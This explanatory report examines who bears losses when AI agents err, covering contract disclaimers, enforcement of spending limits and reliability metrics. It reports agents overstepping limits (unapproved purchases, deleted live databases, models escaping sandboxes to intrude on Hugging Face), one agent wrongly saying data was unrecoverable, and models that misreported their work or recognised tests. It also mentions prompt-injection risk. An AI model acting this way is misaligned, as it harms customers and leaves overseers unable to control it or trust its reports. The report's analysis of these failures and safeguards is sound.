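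Some terms refer to agents directly. Anthropic's consumer terms use the word "Actions" for what its services do on a user's behalf and make the user responsible for all of them. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a warning in Anthropic's terms for developers that actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended". OpenAI's agreement for business customers, as Greenwood quotes it, states that the parties "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors", which makes it harder for a customer to argue that OpenAI owes them the loyalty of a legal agent.

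In November 2026, the terms of OpenAI's ChatGPT Business Hub, a service for companies that want to see how they appear in ChatGPT, included a broad release, a clause by which customers give up legal claims. OpenAI rewrote the terms on 18 November, after a journalist asked about them. According to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, the release now covers claims that arise from a company's Business Agent, essentially a chatbot for that company. One lawyer who spoke to Digiday stressed that businesses still waive some claims connected with the agent. Another thought they could still sue for money but could not ask a court to stop OpenAI from using certain customer data.

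The most discussed clause is Meta's. Dickinson Wright reported in November 2026 that an unnamed large provider had made business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, and the wording matches Commercial Terms that Meta had scheduled for 30 October. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes the clause, in which Meta warns that "AI features may make mistakes" and that results may not be accurate, complete or suitable. Customers are "solely responsible" for these features and any resulting content, and take on all the risks.

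Meta's separate Business AI Terms add an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses and legal costs. National Law Review gives the example of an agent that answers a shop's customers on WhatsApp and misstates its refund policy. The shop may face the customer's claim and also have to pay for Meta's defence.

Meta may never enforce the new Commercial Terms. Legal 500 reported on 23 November that the company had paused them indefinitely after criticism of a provision allowing it to collect material from business customers' websites. The clause still shows how far a provider will go when its customers cannot negotiate. Meta told businesses that disagreed with the terms to stop using its products commercially.

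### Whether a general warning counts as disclosure

Providers have a reasonable case for warning only that an agent may act unexpectedly. The warning is true, and a longer list of failures would still be incomplete and might give customers false confidence. It also gives customers reason to keep limits on the company card and check the orders. IMDA reports that some members of its group think everybody now knows agents are unpredictable, so those who develop, deploy and use them might be taken to have accepted the risk.

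However, the same sentence would be true of an agent that gets one order in a thousand wrong and of one that gets every third order wrong, so it doesn't help a customer choose between them or work out which orders to check. The argument about acceptance also applies more strongly to the provider, which knew about the unpredictability first, chose how much freedom to give the agent and had the chance to test it.

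A general warning not to rely on the system works less well for an agent than for a chatbot. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer can check it before acting on it, but a purchasing agent that orders without asking has already spent the money by the time the office manager sees the result. To follow the warning, she would have to approve each order first, and she would lose most of the benefit she paid for. Such a warning is hard to reconcile with advertising that promises freedom from routine purchasing.

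A general warning should count as disclosure only of failures that the provider did not know about and could not reasonably have found, because the provider cannot honestly say anything more specific about them. It should not count when the provider knows something more specific that would have changed what the customer did. For example, if the software company knows that page timeouts cause duplicate orders, a warning that the agent "may act unexpectedly" will not prompt the office manager to look for duplicates.

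Meta's customers had even less opportunity to act on a warning, since an advertiser can hardly accept the risk of an AI feature it does not know is switched on. Rijo (2026), in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, reports complaints from advertising agencies that Meta's automated tools added links, translations and AI images to advertisements without the advertisers opting in. One agency, Exverus, withdrew live advertisements.

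### When every company disclaims

The problem grows with the number of companies behind an agent. The model developer disclaims responsibility to the agent provider, which disclaims it to the deployer, and so on. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, disclaim responsibility for third-party features. Members of IMDA's group worried that if every company can escape responsibility by warning that something could go wrong, the burden will eventually fall on end users, who are often the least able to understand or prevent the failure.

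The usual reply is that disclosure lets the parties decide in advance who bears which risk. The group itself agreed that contracts can do this efficiently, and gave the example of a company that has staff review an agent's purchases once a week and negotiates a right to cancel them within that week. A customer that knows about a risk can also insure against it, lower the agent's spending limit or ask for a discount.

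This reply works best when both sides can bargain. Mondaq compares agents with cloud computing, where software providers once argued that an outage at their cloud supplier was not their fault. Customers answered that the provider had chosen the supplier and built its product around it, and the industry eventually settled on shared responsibility. On this view, a provider that cannot guarantee how a model will behave can still make a narrower promise backed by testing, oversight and remedies. It should also take full responsibility for what it controls, such as the agent's permissions, the customer's data and the record of what the agent did.

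The bargain is much less real for a consumer or small firm that can only click "accept". Clifford Chance acknowledges that better terms may not be available for off-the-shelf tools. A clear warning may help these customers choose a better product and settings, but it doesn't show that they agreed to a fair division of the losses.

Some providers already accept more duties because their customers need them to. Greenwood notes that companies selling software to law firms often agree to act as the firms' confidential agents so that the firms can protect their clients' legal privilege. He argues that providers of AI agents could also accept limited duties, such as obeying spending limits and disclosing conflicts of interest. He tested a small OpenAI model instructed to follow such a contract, and another model judged that it had behaved properly in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. Some of the failures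 were refusals of requests that the contract allowed. The scenarios were few and hand-picked, so the result is weak evidence of how agents would perform in the market. It does show that a provider can test an agent against defined duties, which is impossible with a disclaimer that the agent may act unexpectedly, because no behavior would breach it.

### Legal limits on disclaimers

Legislatures restrict disclaimers in part because customers rarely negotiate them. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, which closely follows a British statute of 1977, prevents a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. A business can exclude liability for other losses caused by its negligence only if it shows that the term was reasonable. Singapore's Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act gives consumers a remedy against misleading claims and other unfair practices.

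The Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives British consumers further protection. A provider of a service cannot exclude its duty to use reasonable care, and a term does not bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance to her disadvantage, contrary to good faith. But Coyle notes that the Act's usual remedies (repair, repeat performance or a lower price) are often inadequate when an agent has made an expensive, irreversible purchase.

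If the architecture practice were British, it could not use the consumer rules, because it is a business, but it could still challenge the software company's standard terms under the 1977 Act. A court would consider the parties' bargaining strength and whether the practice knew or ought to have known about the term. In judging a cap of $480, it would also consider the software company's resources for meeting a larger claim and whether the company could have bought insurance. The company would be in a much better position if it had warned the office manager about duplicate orders and given her a setting to block them than if it had told her only that the agent might make mistakes.

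## Keeping an agent within its declared limits

The office manager can plan around a $500 limit only if the purchasing agent keeps to it. The software company can write "never place an order above $500" into the agent's instructions, and the model will usually comply. To enforce the limit, the company can also run an ordinary program that checks every order and rejects any above $500, whatever the model has concluded.

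A limit is much harder to get around when a fixed program checks it than when it is only a sentence in the model's instructions. The model can reinterpret that sentence, and an attacker can override it with hidden text. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly*, an article on agents that move money or change important records, illustrates this with a limit of $10,000 a trade.

Enforcing the limits adds a delay at each check, and somebody has to write the rules, update them and store the records. According to the article, this effort is excessive for low-risk assistants that only find and summarise information. But a purchasing agent spends its customers' money, and a program can compare a total with $500 in a fraction of a second, so the software company would have little excuse for relying on the instruction alone.

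Every control has gaps, so providers combine several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this defence in depth: if one layer fails, the others may still prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone in time to intervene. Suppose the office manager asks the purchasing agent for enough toner to last the year, and the agent chooses a $1,900 bulk pack.

### Training and instructions

The model developer can train a model to stay within what a user has authorised and to ask when it is unsure. This training can help even in situations nobody foresaw. A well-trained model might notice that $1,900 is a lot to spend on toner and ask the office manager first, even if the software company had forgotten to give it a limit. But the model can't learn the $500 limit from its general training, and training makes overstepping less frequent without preventing it entirely.

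OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model released in September, stays within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. It was still flagged in some cases, and OpenAI was testing its own product. The software company can't retrain a model it rents, but it can test several models on orders near the limit and choose the one that oversteps least.

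Instructions supply the specific limits. The provider can change instructions in minutes and use them to express limits that are hard to turn into a formula, such as "buy only what an office would normally use". An instruction would probably stop the $1,900 order, but it might fail if the model applied the limit to each cartridge or split the purchase into four orders of $475. Hidden text on a seller's page might also cause the model to act as if the limit had changed.

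Instructing an agent to resist such attacks helps only partly. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) cites tests by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev in which a warning about untrusted material reduced one kind of contamination of an agent's working information from 88.8 percent to 33.3 percent. The warning was worth adding, but a failure rate of one in three is too high for a payment control.

### Permissions, checks and spending limits

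Permissions limit what an agent can do, however it interprets its instructions. If the practice's account with a seller doesn't allow gift cards, the agent can't buy any there. AAIF recommends permissions that cover a single approved action and expire once used. For example, the software company could let the agent place one order with one seller for up to $500.

This would stop the $1,900 order only if the seller's system can attach an amount to the permission. If the seller offers only a general right to place orders, the order for the bulk pack goes through. A narrow permission also can't distinguish a sensible order from a foolish one, so an agent allowed to spend $500 on toner could still buy toner for the wrong printer.

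A separate check examines each action the agent proposes before it is carried out. In Stack Overflow's design, the agent can look up information but has no credentials to change anything in the outside world. It sends each proposal to another program, which applies the rules and decides whether the action goes ahead. For the toner, that program would compare the $1,900 price with the $500 limit and either reject the order or refer it to the office manager. The model's explanation would make no difference, however convincing, because the program reads only fields such as price and seller.

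The check covers only the rules somebody has written. Stack Overflow's sample contract for an insurance agent caps the value of the property it may insure and bans two industries. The agent's instructions tell it to charge a premium of about 2 percent of that value, but the contract sets no minimum premium. An agent that offered to insure a building for a tenth of the usual price could therefore stay within every limit in the contract. Similarly, four toner orders of $475 each would pass a check applied to each order separately.

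The check also needs correct information. AAIF gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to change the address on account 123, but a typo in the support ticket leads the agent to change account 132 instead. The customer database reports success because the agent had permission to change either account. A policy program can catch the mistake if it has an independent record of what the customer approved, but not if it relies on the same faulty ticket. The purchasing agent's check would have a similar weakness if it took the price from the agent's own summary and the summary left out delivery charges.

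A spending limit on the payment card works outside the provider's software, so the card company declines a charge above $500 even if the agent has found a way around the provider's check. A monthly limit of $1,000 would block the third of the four $475 orders. However, a card limit does not stop an order that the seller invoices later.

The practice controls its own card, and in the earlier example it had left the limit at $5,000. The software company could cap the agent's spending by supplying a virtual card, a separate card number with its own limit, for the agent's purchases. At the least, it could prompt the practice to lower the limit when the practice connects its card.

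### Human confirmation and revocation

If the agent has to ask the office manager before it buys, she can reject the bulk pack and catch mistakes that no rule covers, such as toner for a printer the practice no longer owns. But approving every order takes time, and people stop reading requests when they pile up. Stack Overflow describes this happening to staff who supervise dozens of agents. As the queue grows and nothing has gone badly wrong yet, they start clicking "approve" without reading the details.

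It proposes sending people only the exceptions. In one of its examples, an AI insurance agent may quote for property worth up to £10 million, so a senior underwriter reviews a £15 million building but not every £2 million one. The system also refers a case when the agent's stated confidence falls below a threshold. Models estimate their own uncertainty poorly, so fixed limits have to apply even when the agent reports high confidence. The system should also limit referrals, for example by suspending an agent after three in an hour until someone finds out what is wrong.

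With a threshold of $500, the office manager would be asked to approve the bulk pack and few other orders. The four smaller orders wouldn't reach her unless the system added them together. Her approval should apply to one seller, one item and one total price. Stack Overflow recommends checking again just before an approved action runs, so if she approves a $620 order and the price has risen to $790 by the time the agent buys, the program should stop and request her approval again.

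*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic study of who should control an agent's use of a person's accounts, recommends extra confirmation for irreversible payments, legally binding submissions, changes to security settings and the deletion of important data. The software around the model should require this confirmation, because a model that is only told to ask first may fail to ask.

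Revocation withdraws the agent's authority altogether. Zhang and Xu argue that it should cancel the agent's credentials and stop pending actions, while the user keeps her account. Revocation would let the office manager prevent further orders, but the $1,900 order would stand unless the seller agreed to cancel it. She would also have to notice the problem first, which depends on how well the provider and the practice monitor the agent after release.

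The stop has to work quickly, even when the agent is halfway through a plan. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI has built a control that halts further model output in its research work within 35 seconds of a command. The control is part of the shared system that runs the models, so research projects don't each need their own off switch. Commercial providers could copy this design, though an agent that placed an order every five seconds could still place seven more before it stopped.

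### Agents that exceeded their scope

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking him. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for approval before buying anything, and it acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. The same failure on a business account could cost thousands of dollars.

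In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database, although he had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. This change would limit what the agent could reach, rather than rely on it to follow instructions as Lemkin had.

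In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent used a credential that the company had created for a minor task but that also permitted deletion. Cursor's maker might have prevented the loss by blocking destructive commands, the hosting company by offering narrower credentials, and PocketOS by denying the agent access to the credential.

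AI companies also disclosed cases in 2026 in which their models entered computer systems without permission. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes one that occurred during internal tests of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards. The models got past controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Anthropic identified three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests, and Meta and Google also disclosed intrusions.

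TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, an opinion piece by an employee of the security company Forescout, notes that some of these cases involved configuration errors. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but the testing environment was still connected to the internet, so the instructions and the technology set different boundaries.

These incidents show that a capable agent can find gaps in enforcement as well as misread instructions. They happened while developers tested their own models, so they don't show how often a purchasing agent will exceed its limits. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely only on sandboxing, which isolates a model in a restricted environment. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A purchasing agent can't work under that restriction because it has to reach sellers' websites.

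ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the incidents also led California to sue OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested the alleged number of incidents.

### A model withheld for exceeding its authority

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to release it in ChatGPT and Codex in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor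 and at times misreported what it had done.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn’t quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it reported its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). So OpenAI tested for overstepping before release and treated the result as a reason to hold back a major product. Other companies that build agents could do the same.

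Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. According to the new model's system card, quoted by the AI blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work.

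This comparison is with the model OpenAI released in early September, so it doesn't show how far the company corrected the faults in the model it withheld. The card also records more signs that the new model recognises when it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer, so good results are weaker evidence.

The fault in reporting could affect the architecture practice directly. If the office manager's weekly review relies on the agent's own summary, she may never learn that the agent split an order because the check had rejected the first attempt. The software company should base her review on the ordering program's records instead.

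### Whether the provider should answer for out-of-scope acts

If the seller won't take the toner back, either the practice or the software company that provides the agent has to bear the cost. The software company sets the agent's limits and can enforce them, while the practice can't see how they work or change them. If a loss should fall on whoever was best placed to prevent it, the software company should bear this one.

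Zhang and Xu apply a similar principle, that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. They propose dividing responsibility among the agent provider, the platform where the user has her account, the account holder and an independent body that would certify agents. The examples below, which apply their proposal to the purchasing agent, are not theirs.

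| Party | Main responsibilities in Zhang and Xu's table | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Acts outside the agent's scope, unsafe automation it controls, privacy breaches, missing logs, misleading compliance claims, failure to respect a revocation | The agent keeps ordering after the practice has withdrawn its authority |
| Host platform | Arbitrary exclusion of certified agents, refusal of valid credentials, careless login or interface security | A flaw in the seller's login lets a stranger place orders |
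| Account holder | Deliberate use of a malicious agent, fraudulent instructions, unlawful use, knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations | The office manager turns off the $500 check after an explicit warning |
| Independent certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review, failure to update standards or follow its own procedures | The certifier skips a required test of the spending check |

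Zhang and Xu designed this allocation for a system in which certified agents would have a protected right to operate their users' accounts. They call it one possible allocation and acknowledge that their economic model doesn't produce a unique liability rule. They use "scope" to mean what the user has authorised within her existing account rights. The table therefore clearly applies to an order the office manager had forbidden, but it applies less clearly to one that only exceeds the limit on the product page. It also leaves out the model developer.

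Providers set only some of an agent's limits. Deployers set others and often widen the agent's permissions. A provider could fairly object to paying for freedom it never gave the agent, so who should pay depends largely on what the deployer changed. When the practice leaves its card limit at $5,000, it goes without a backup, but the software company's own $500 check should still work. If the office manager turns off that check after the software company has explained the consequences, the practice should bear the resulting loss.

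Zhang and Xu's test is whether the account holder knowingly overrode a required warning. It would not excuse a provider that had set a broad permission by default or buried the warning in a manual. It doesn't settle who should bear the loss when a deployer carelessly widens permissions without seeing any warning. Sharing the loss seems fairest there, because the provider decided which settings customers could change and could have set a maximum.

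Providers are most clearly able to enforce limits on amounts, sellers and types of action, because a program can check these. The check applies to the proposed order, so even a provider that rents its model doesn't need to predict what the model will propose. Limits that depend on meaning are harder to enforce. A program can't easily decide whether a $400 coffee machine counts as office supplies, so the provider might turn the limit into a list of product categories or refer doubtful orders to a person. If neither is practical, it should tell customers that the limit is approximate.

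Limits are also harder to enforce when an agent runs on the customer's computer with the customer's credentials, as many coding agents do. The provider can still set safe defaults, but the customer may be able to change them or give the agent another way to reach the files they block.

A more serious objection is that if OpenAI couldn't contain agents within its own systems, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed, a small software company can hardly guarantee that nothing will get around its controls. However, OpenAI was testing hacking ability with reduced safeguards. A purchasing agent that can't run code and never holds the card number has far fewer ways to get around a spending check. Even so, enforcement can fail without anyone being careless, and whether the provider should pay in that case is a question of liability without fault.

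The principal can see and alter some of the limits. The office manager can read the $500 figure on the product page, lower the card limit and review the orders each week, and a large business may be able to negotiate its own settings and inspect the logs. But the office manager usually can't tell whether a program enforces the $500 limit or the model has only been instructed to follow it, because the product page looks the same in both cases. She may find out only when the agent overspends.

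A provider could remove this uncertainty by stating which declared limits its software enforces and which it only instructs the agent to follow. A customer who knew that the $500 limit was only an instruction would have good reason to lower the card limit herself, and would bear more of the responsibility if she didn't.

Even when all three premises hold, other companies may have been able to prevent the same loss. In the PocketOS case, a rule that put the whole loss on the party best able to prevent it would not account for what the others could have done. A court or contract could instead make the agent's provider liable to the customer first and let it recover a share from a hosting company whose credentials were too broad. The customer would then not have to work out which company's control had failed.

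Such a rule would help the practice little under the $480 liability cap from the earlier example, because the practice would still have to pay $1,420 of the cost of the toner. A provider may also be unable to pay a large claim. Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk agents may have to carry insurance or post a bond before they can be certified.

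## Measuring the reliability of reasoning and execution

A spending check can stop the purchasing agent from paying $1,900 for toner, but it can't ensure that the agent buys the right toner or buys it only once. A $60 cartridge that fits none of the practice's printers is within every limit the software company has set. Whether the office manager gets what she asked for depends on how reliably the agent reasons and carries out its plans.

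### Misreading an order and placing it twice

Suppose the office manager asks for black toner for the upstairs printer. The agent looks through past orders, finds a cartridge the practice bought a year ago and orders the same one. The practice has since replaced that printer, so the cartridge doesn't fit. This is a reasoning failure because the agent misread the facts and made a bad plan, which it then carried out correctly.

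On another day the agent picks the right cartridge and submits the order, but the seller's page takes too long to respond. The agent's software records a timeout and submits the order again, although the seller had already received the first one. Two cartridges arrive and the practice pays for both. This is an execution failure, because the plan was sound but one step ran twice.

The software company can fix the double order with ordinary code, whichever model the agent runs on. It can give each order a reference number that the seller's system will accept only once, or make the agent check the order history before it tries again. No such rule can determine which printer the office manager means. The company can make misreadings rarer, but not eliminate them, by keeping a list of the practice's current printers, having the agent ask when two cartridges look plausible, or renting a better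 model.

Compensation is also simpler for the double order than for the wrong cartridge. The seller's records show two identical purchases a minute apart, so the loss is the price of one cartridge and nobody can blame the office manager's wording. If the agent buys the wrong cartridge, the software company may argue that "the upstairs printer" was ambiguous, or that the practice should have told it about the replacement. The parties then have to dispute what a competent reader would have understood.

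The two kinds of failure can overlap. If the wrapper resends the order automatically, the fault lies in execution. If the model reads the timeout message, wrongly concludes that the seller never received the order and calls the ordering tool again, a reasoning failure has caused the double order. The trace should show which happened. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) lists five points where a tool-using agent can fail: choosing the tool, filling in its inputs, running it, interpreting the result, and the reasoning that follows. Only running the tool is purely a matter of execution.

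Reasoning seems to cause more errors than execution. *OmniaBench* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, attributes most of their errors to planning over many steps, keeping to constraints and adjusting after feedback. Badly formatted or repeated tool calls account for a much smaller share. However, a count of errors doesn't show how serious they are, since a repeated web search wastes a second and a repeated order wastes $60.

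Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) define reasoning failure more strictly in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a survey published in September. They include correct answers reached through invalid steps. An agent that chooses the right cartridge only because the seller listed it first satisfies the office manager today but may get the next order wrong. They also count it as a success when an agent recognises that it lacks the information to decide and asks a person.

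This definition is sensible, but applying it is much harder than testing whether the right toner arrived. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can write a fluent justification after making a choice, so the reasoning in a trace may not be what produced that choice.

### What a success rate leaves out

Most tests give an agent one attempt at each task and report the share it completed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University consider this figure too narrow. They studied how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other systems whose failures can kill, and found four recurring concerns.

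| Dimension | Question | What the Princeton group measures | Example of a weakness in the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, cost | The same toner request succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | Success with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded requests | A seller renames a box on its order form and orders start to fail |
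| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | It reports 95 percent confidence in the wrong cartridge |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm | It pays a seller the wrong amount |

The group uses twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. "Safety" here covers only the damage an agent does while attempting a legitimate task. The study doesn't test deliberate attacks such as prompt injection.

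### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, testers run each task several times and note the share of runs that succeed, p. The score for one task is:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The agent's score is the average of its scores on all tasks. If the agent always succeeds on a task, p is 1 and the task score is 1. If it always fails, p is 0 and the task score is still 1, because the squaring removes the minus sign. If it succeeds exactly half the time, the task score is 0.

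Suppose two purchasing agents each have a 50 percent success rate on a set of test orders. One gets every paper order right and every toner order wrong, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 50 percent chance of getting each order right, so its consistency is 0. The first agent's customer can order toner herself, but the second agent's customer has to check every order. Consistency also affects how much anyone can learn by rerunning a disputed order.

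The Princeton group runs each task five times, so a task can score only 1 (all five runs agree), 0.36 (four agree) or 0.04 (three agree). Five tosses of a fair coin sometimes all match by luck, so an agent whose success on each run was a coin toss would average about 0.2. An average near 0.2 should therefore be read as chance.

Earlier versions of the paper had a faulty formula that gave 0 to any task where the runs disagreed at all, so consistency figures quoted from those versions are too low. The formula above is the corrected one.

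The chance that an agent succeeds every time falls quickly as it repeats a task. An agent with a 75 percent chance of success on each attempt has about a 32 percent chance of succeeding four times in a row (0.75⁴). The same calculation applies to the steps within one task. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and any error ruins the result, a 50-step task succeeds only about 60 percent of the time.

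Both calculations assume that each attempt or step is independent of the others. An agent that always succeeds on the same 75 percent of its tasks and always fails the rest would succeed four times in a row on 75 percent of them. Testers can find out where a real agent lies between these extremes by reporting both pass@k, which is how often it succeeds in at least one of k runs, and pass^k, which is how often it succeeds in all k.

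The "at least one" figure is useful to a programmer who can generate five versions of some code and keep the one that works, but it doesn't help the office manager much, because the purchasing agent sends its first attempt to the seller.

Rabanser and colleagues also compare the routes an agent takes and what they cost. An agent that searches, compares and orders in a different sequence each time is harder to audit. The researchers accept, though, that varied routes can be useful in creative work, and suggest leaving this metric out for such work. Variation in cost matters to whoever pays for the model. In their example, an agent uses 1,000 tokens (the small units of text by which developers usually charge) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request.

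### Robustness

Fault robustness compares the agent's success rate when tools misbehave with its rate when they work:

fault robustness = success rate with faults ÷ success rate without faults (at most 1)

If the purchasing agent completes 80 percent of orders normally and 72 percent when sellers' pages fail at random, it scores 0.9, the ratio of the second rate to the first. An agent that completes 20 percent in both conditions scores a perfect 1, so the score means little without the success rate. The group uses the same ratio for changed data formats and reworded requests.

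The group's fault test is fairly mild because its program recovers from most of the faults it introduces. It introduces a fault into one in five calls. Timeouts make up 30 percent of these faults, and the rest include server errors, refusals because of too many requests, and broken connections. According to the published pseudocode, the program then makes up to three attempts to recover, with chances of success of 30, 50 and 70 percent. All three attempts fail only about 10 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent ends up without a result on roughly 2 percent of its calls. This low failure rate may partly explain why most models scored close to 1.

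The test also can't detect the double order. In the pseudocode, a call that times out permanently never reaches the tool, so retrying it does no harm. To find out whether its agent buys twice, the software company would need a test in which the seller accepts the order but the reply gets lost.

### Predictability

An agent that knows when it is likely to fail can ask for help. Calibration measures whether its stated confidence matches its results. Testers sort the tasks into groups by confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

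calibration = 1 − the sum over groups of (group's share of tasks × gap between confidence and success rate)

For example, the purchasing agent reports 90 percent confidence in 60 of 100 orders and gets 54 of them right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy in that group is zero. It reports 70 percent confidence in the other 40 but gets 20 right, a gap of 20 points. The calibration score is 1 − (0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 0.92.

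An agent can be well calibrated and still give no useful warning of its errors. If it gets 14 orders in 1,000 wrong and reports 98.6 percent confidence in every order, it is perfectly calibrated, but the office manager can't tell which 14 to check. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success.

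The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is 1 minus the average squared difference, over all tasks, between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The group uses it as the overall score for predictability.

To obtain these figures, the group asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished the task. Any customer could do the same, since this requires no access to the model's internals. But a purchasing agent would have to give its rating before it sent the order, so the results might differ.

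### Safety

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm it does:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity in those tasks)

Severity has three values: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If one task contains several violations, only the worst counts.

An agent that commits a violation of maximum severity in 1 percent of its tasks scores 1 − (0.01 × 1), or 0.99. An agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, in 4 percent of its tasks scores 1 − (0.04 × 0.25), also 0.99. A purchasing agent that skips a routine confirmation in 4 of every 100 orders therefore gets the same score as one that pays a fraudster in 1 of every 100.

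The group's overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because a near-perfect safety score, such as 0.99, would raise the average and hide rare disasters. The group recommends treating any decline in safety as a separate reason not to release an agent.

### The Princeton experiment

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, a period it describes as 24 months. It ran them on two existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or paying refunds. The group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors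 in the other 24.

Each model attempted each task five times. The group also tested the models with faulty tools, altered data formats, and five rewordings of every request, which GPT-4o wrote to include realistic typos and abbreviations.

Accuracy rose steadily over the period, while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely noticeable on GAIA. The group suggests that τ-bench's fixed tools and rules may make consistent behaviour easier, whereas GAIA's open-ended web searches can go wrong in more ways.

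The dimensions behaved quite differently from one another:

- Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The group's explanation is that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem, so its runs vary more.
- Most models coped well with faulty tools and changed formats, but many did worse when someone reworded the request.
- Calibration improved clearly in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models got worse.
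- Recent models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violations at every stage were wrong charges and refunds.

The weakness with reworded requests and the errors with money both matter for a purchasing agent, because the office manager won't phrase her requests the same way every week and every completed request leads to a payment.

The group's method of calculating overall reliability makes the contrast with accuracy look somewhat sharper than it is. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the full results, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The agent that fails five out of six tasks still scores 0.69, because it fails consistently and faults rarely make its results any worse. Reliability therefore had less room to rise than accuracy. Outcome consistency, which matters most to a customer, makes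 up only a ninth of the overall score.

The group defends measuring reliability separately against the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. It concedes that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. But current agents are far from never failing, and two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways.

### Whether the newest models are more reliable

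The final version of the study added four models released between February and May 2026. All four were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. Princeton has not tested any model released after May 2026.

Li, Ko and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft or had been interns there, tested newer models in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026). They ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. A program then checked the resulting records and failed any run that left out a required change or made an extra one, such as placing the right order twice.

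| Model | Success on a single run | Success on all 20 runs | All 20 as a share of single-run success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 80% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.28% | 11.75% | 25% |

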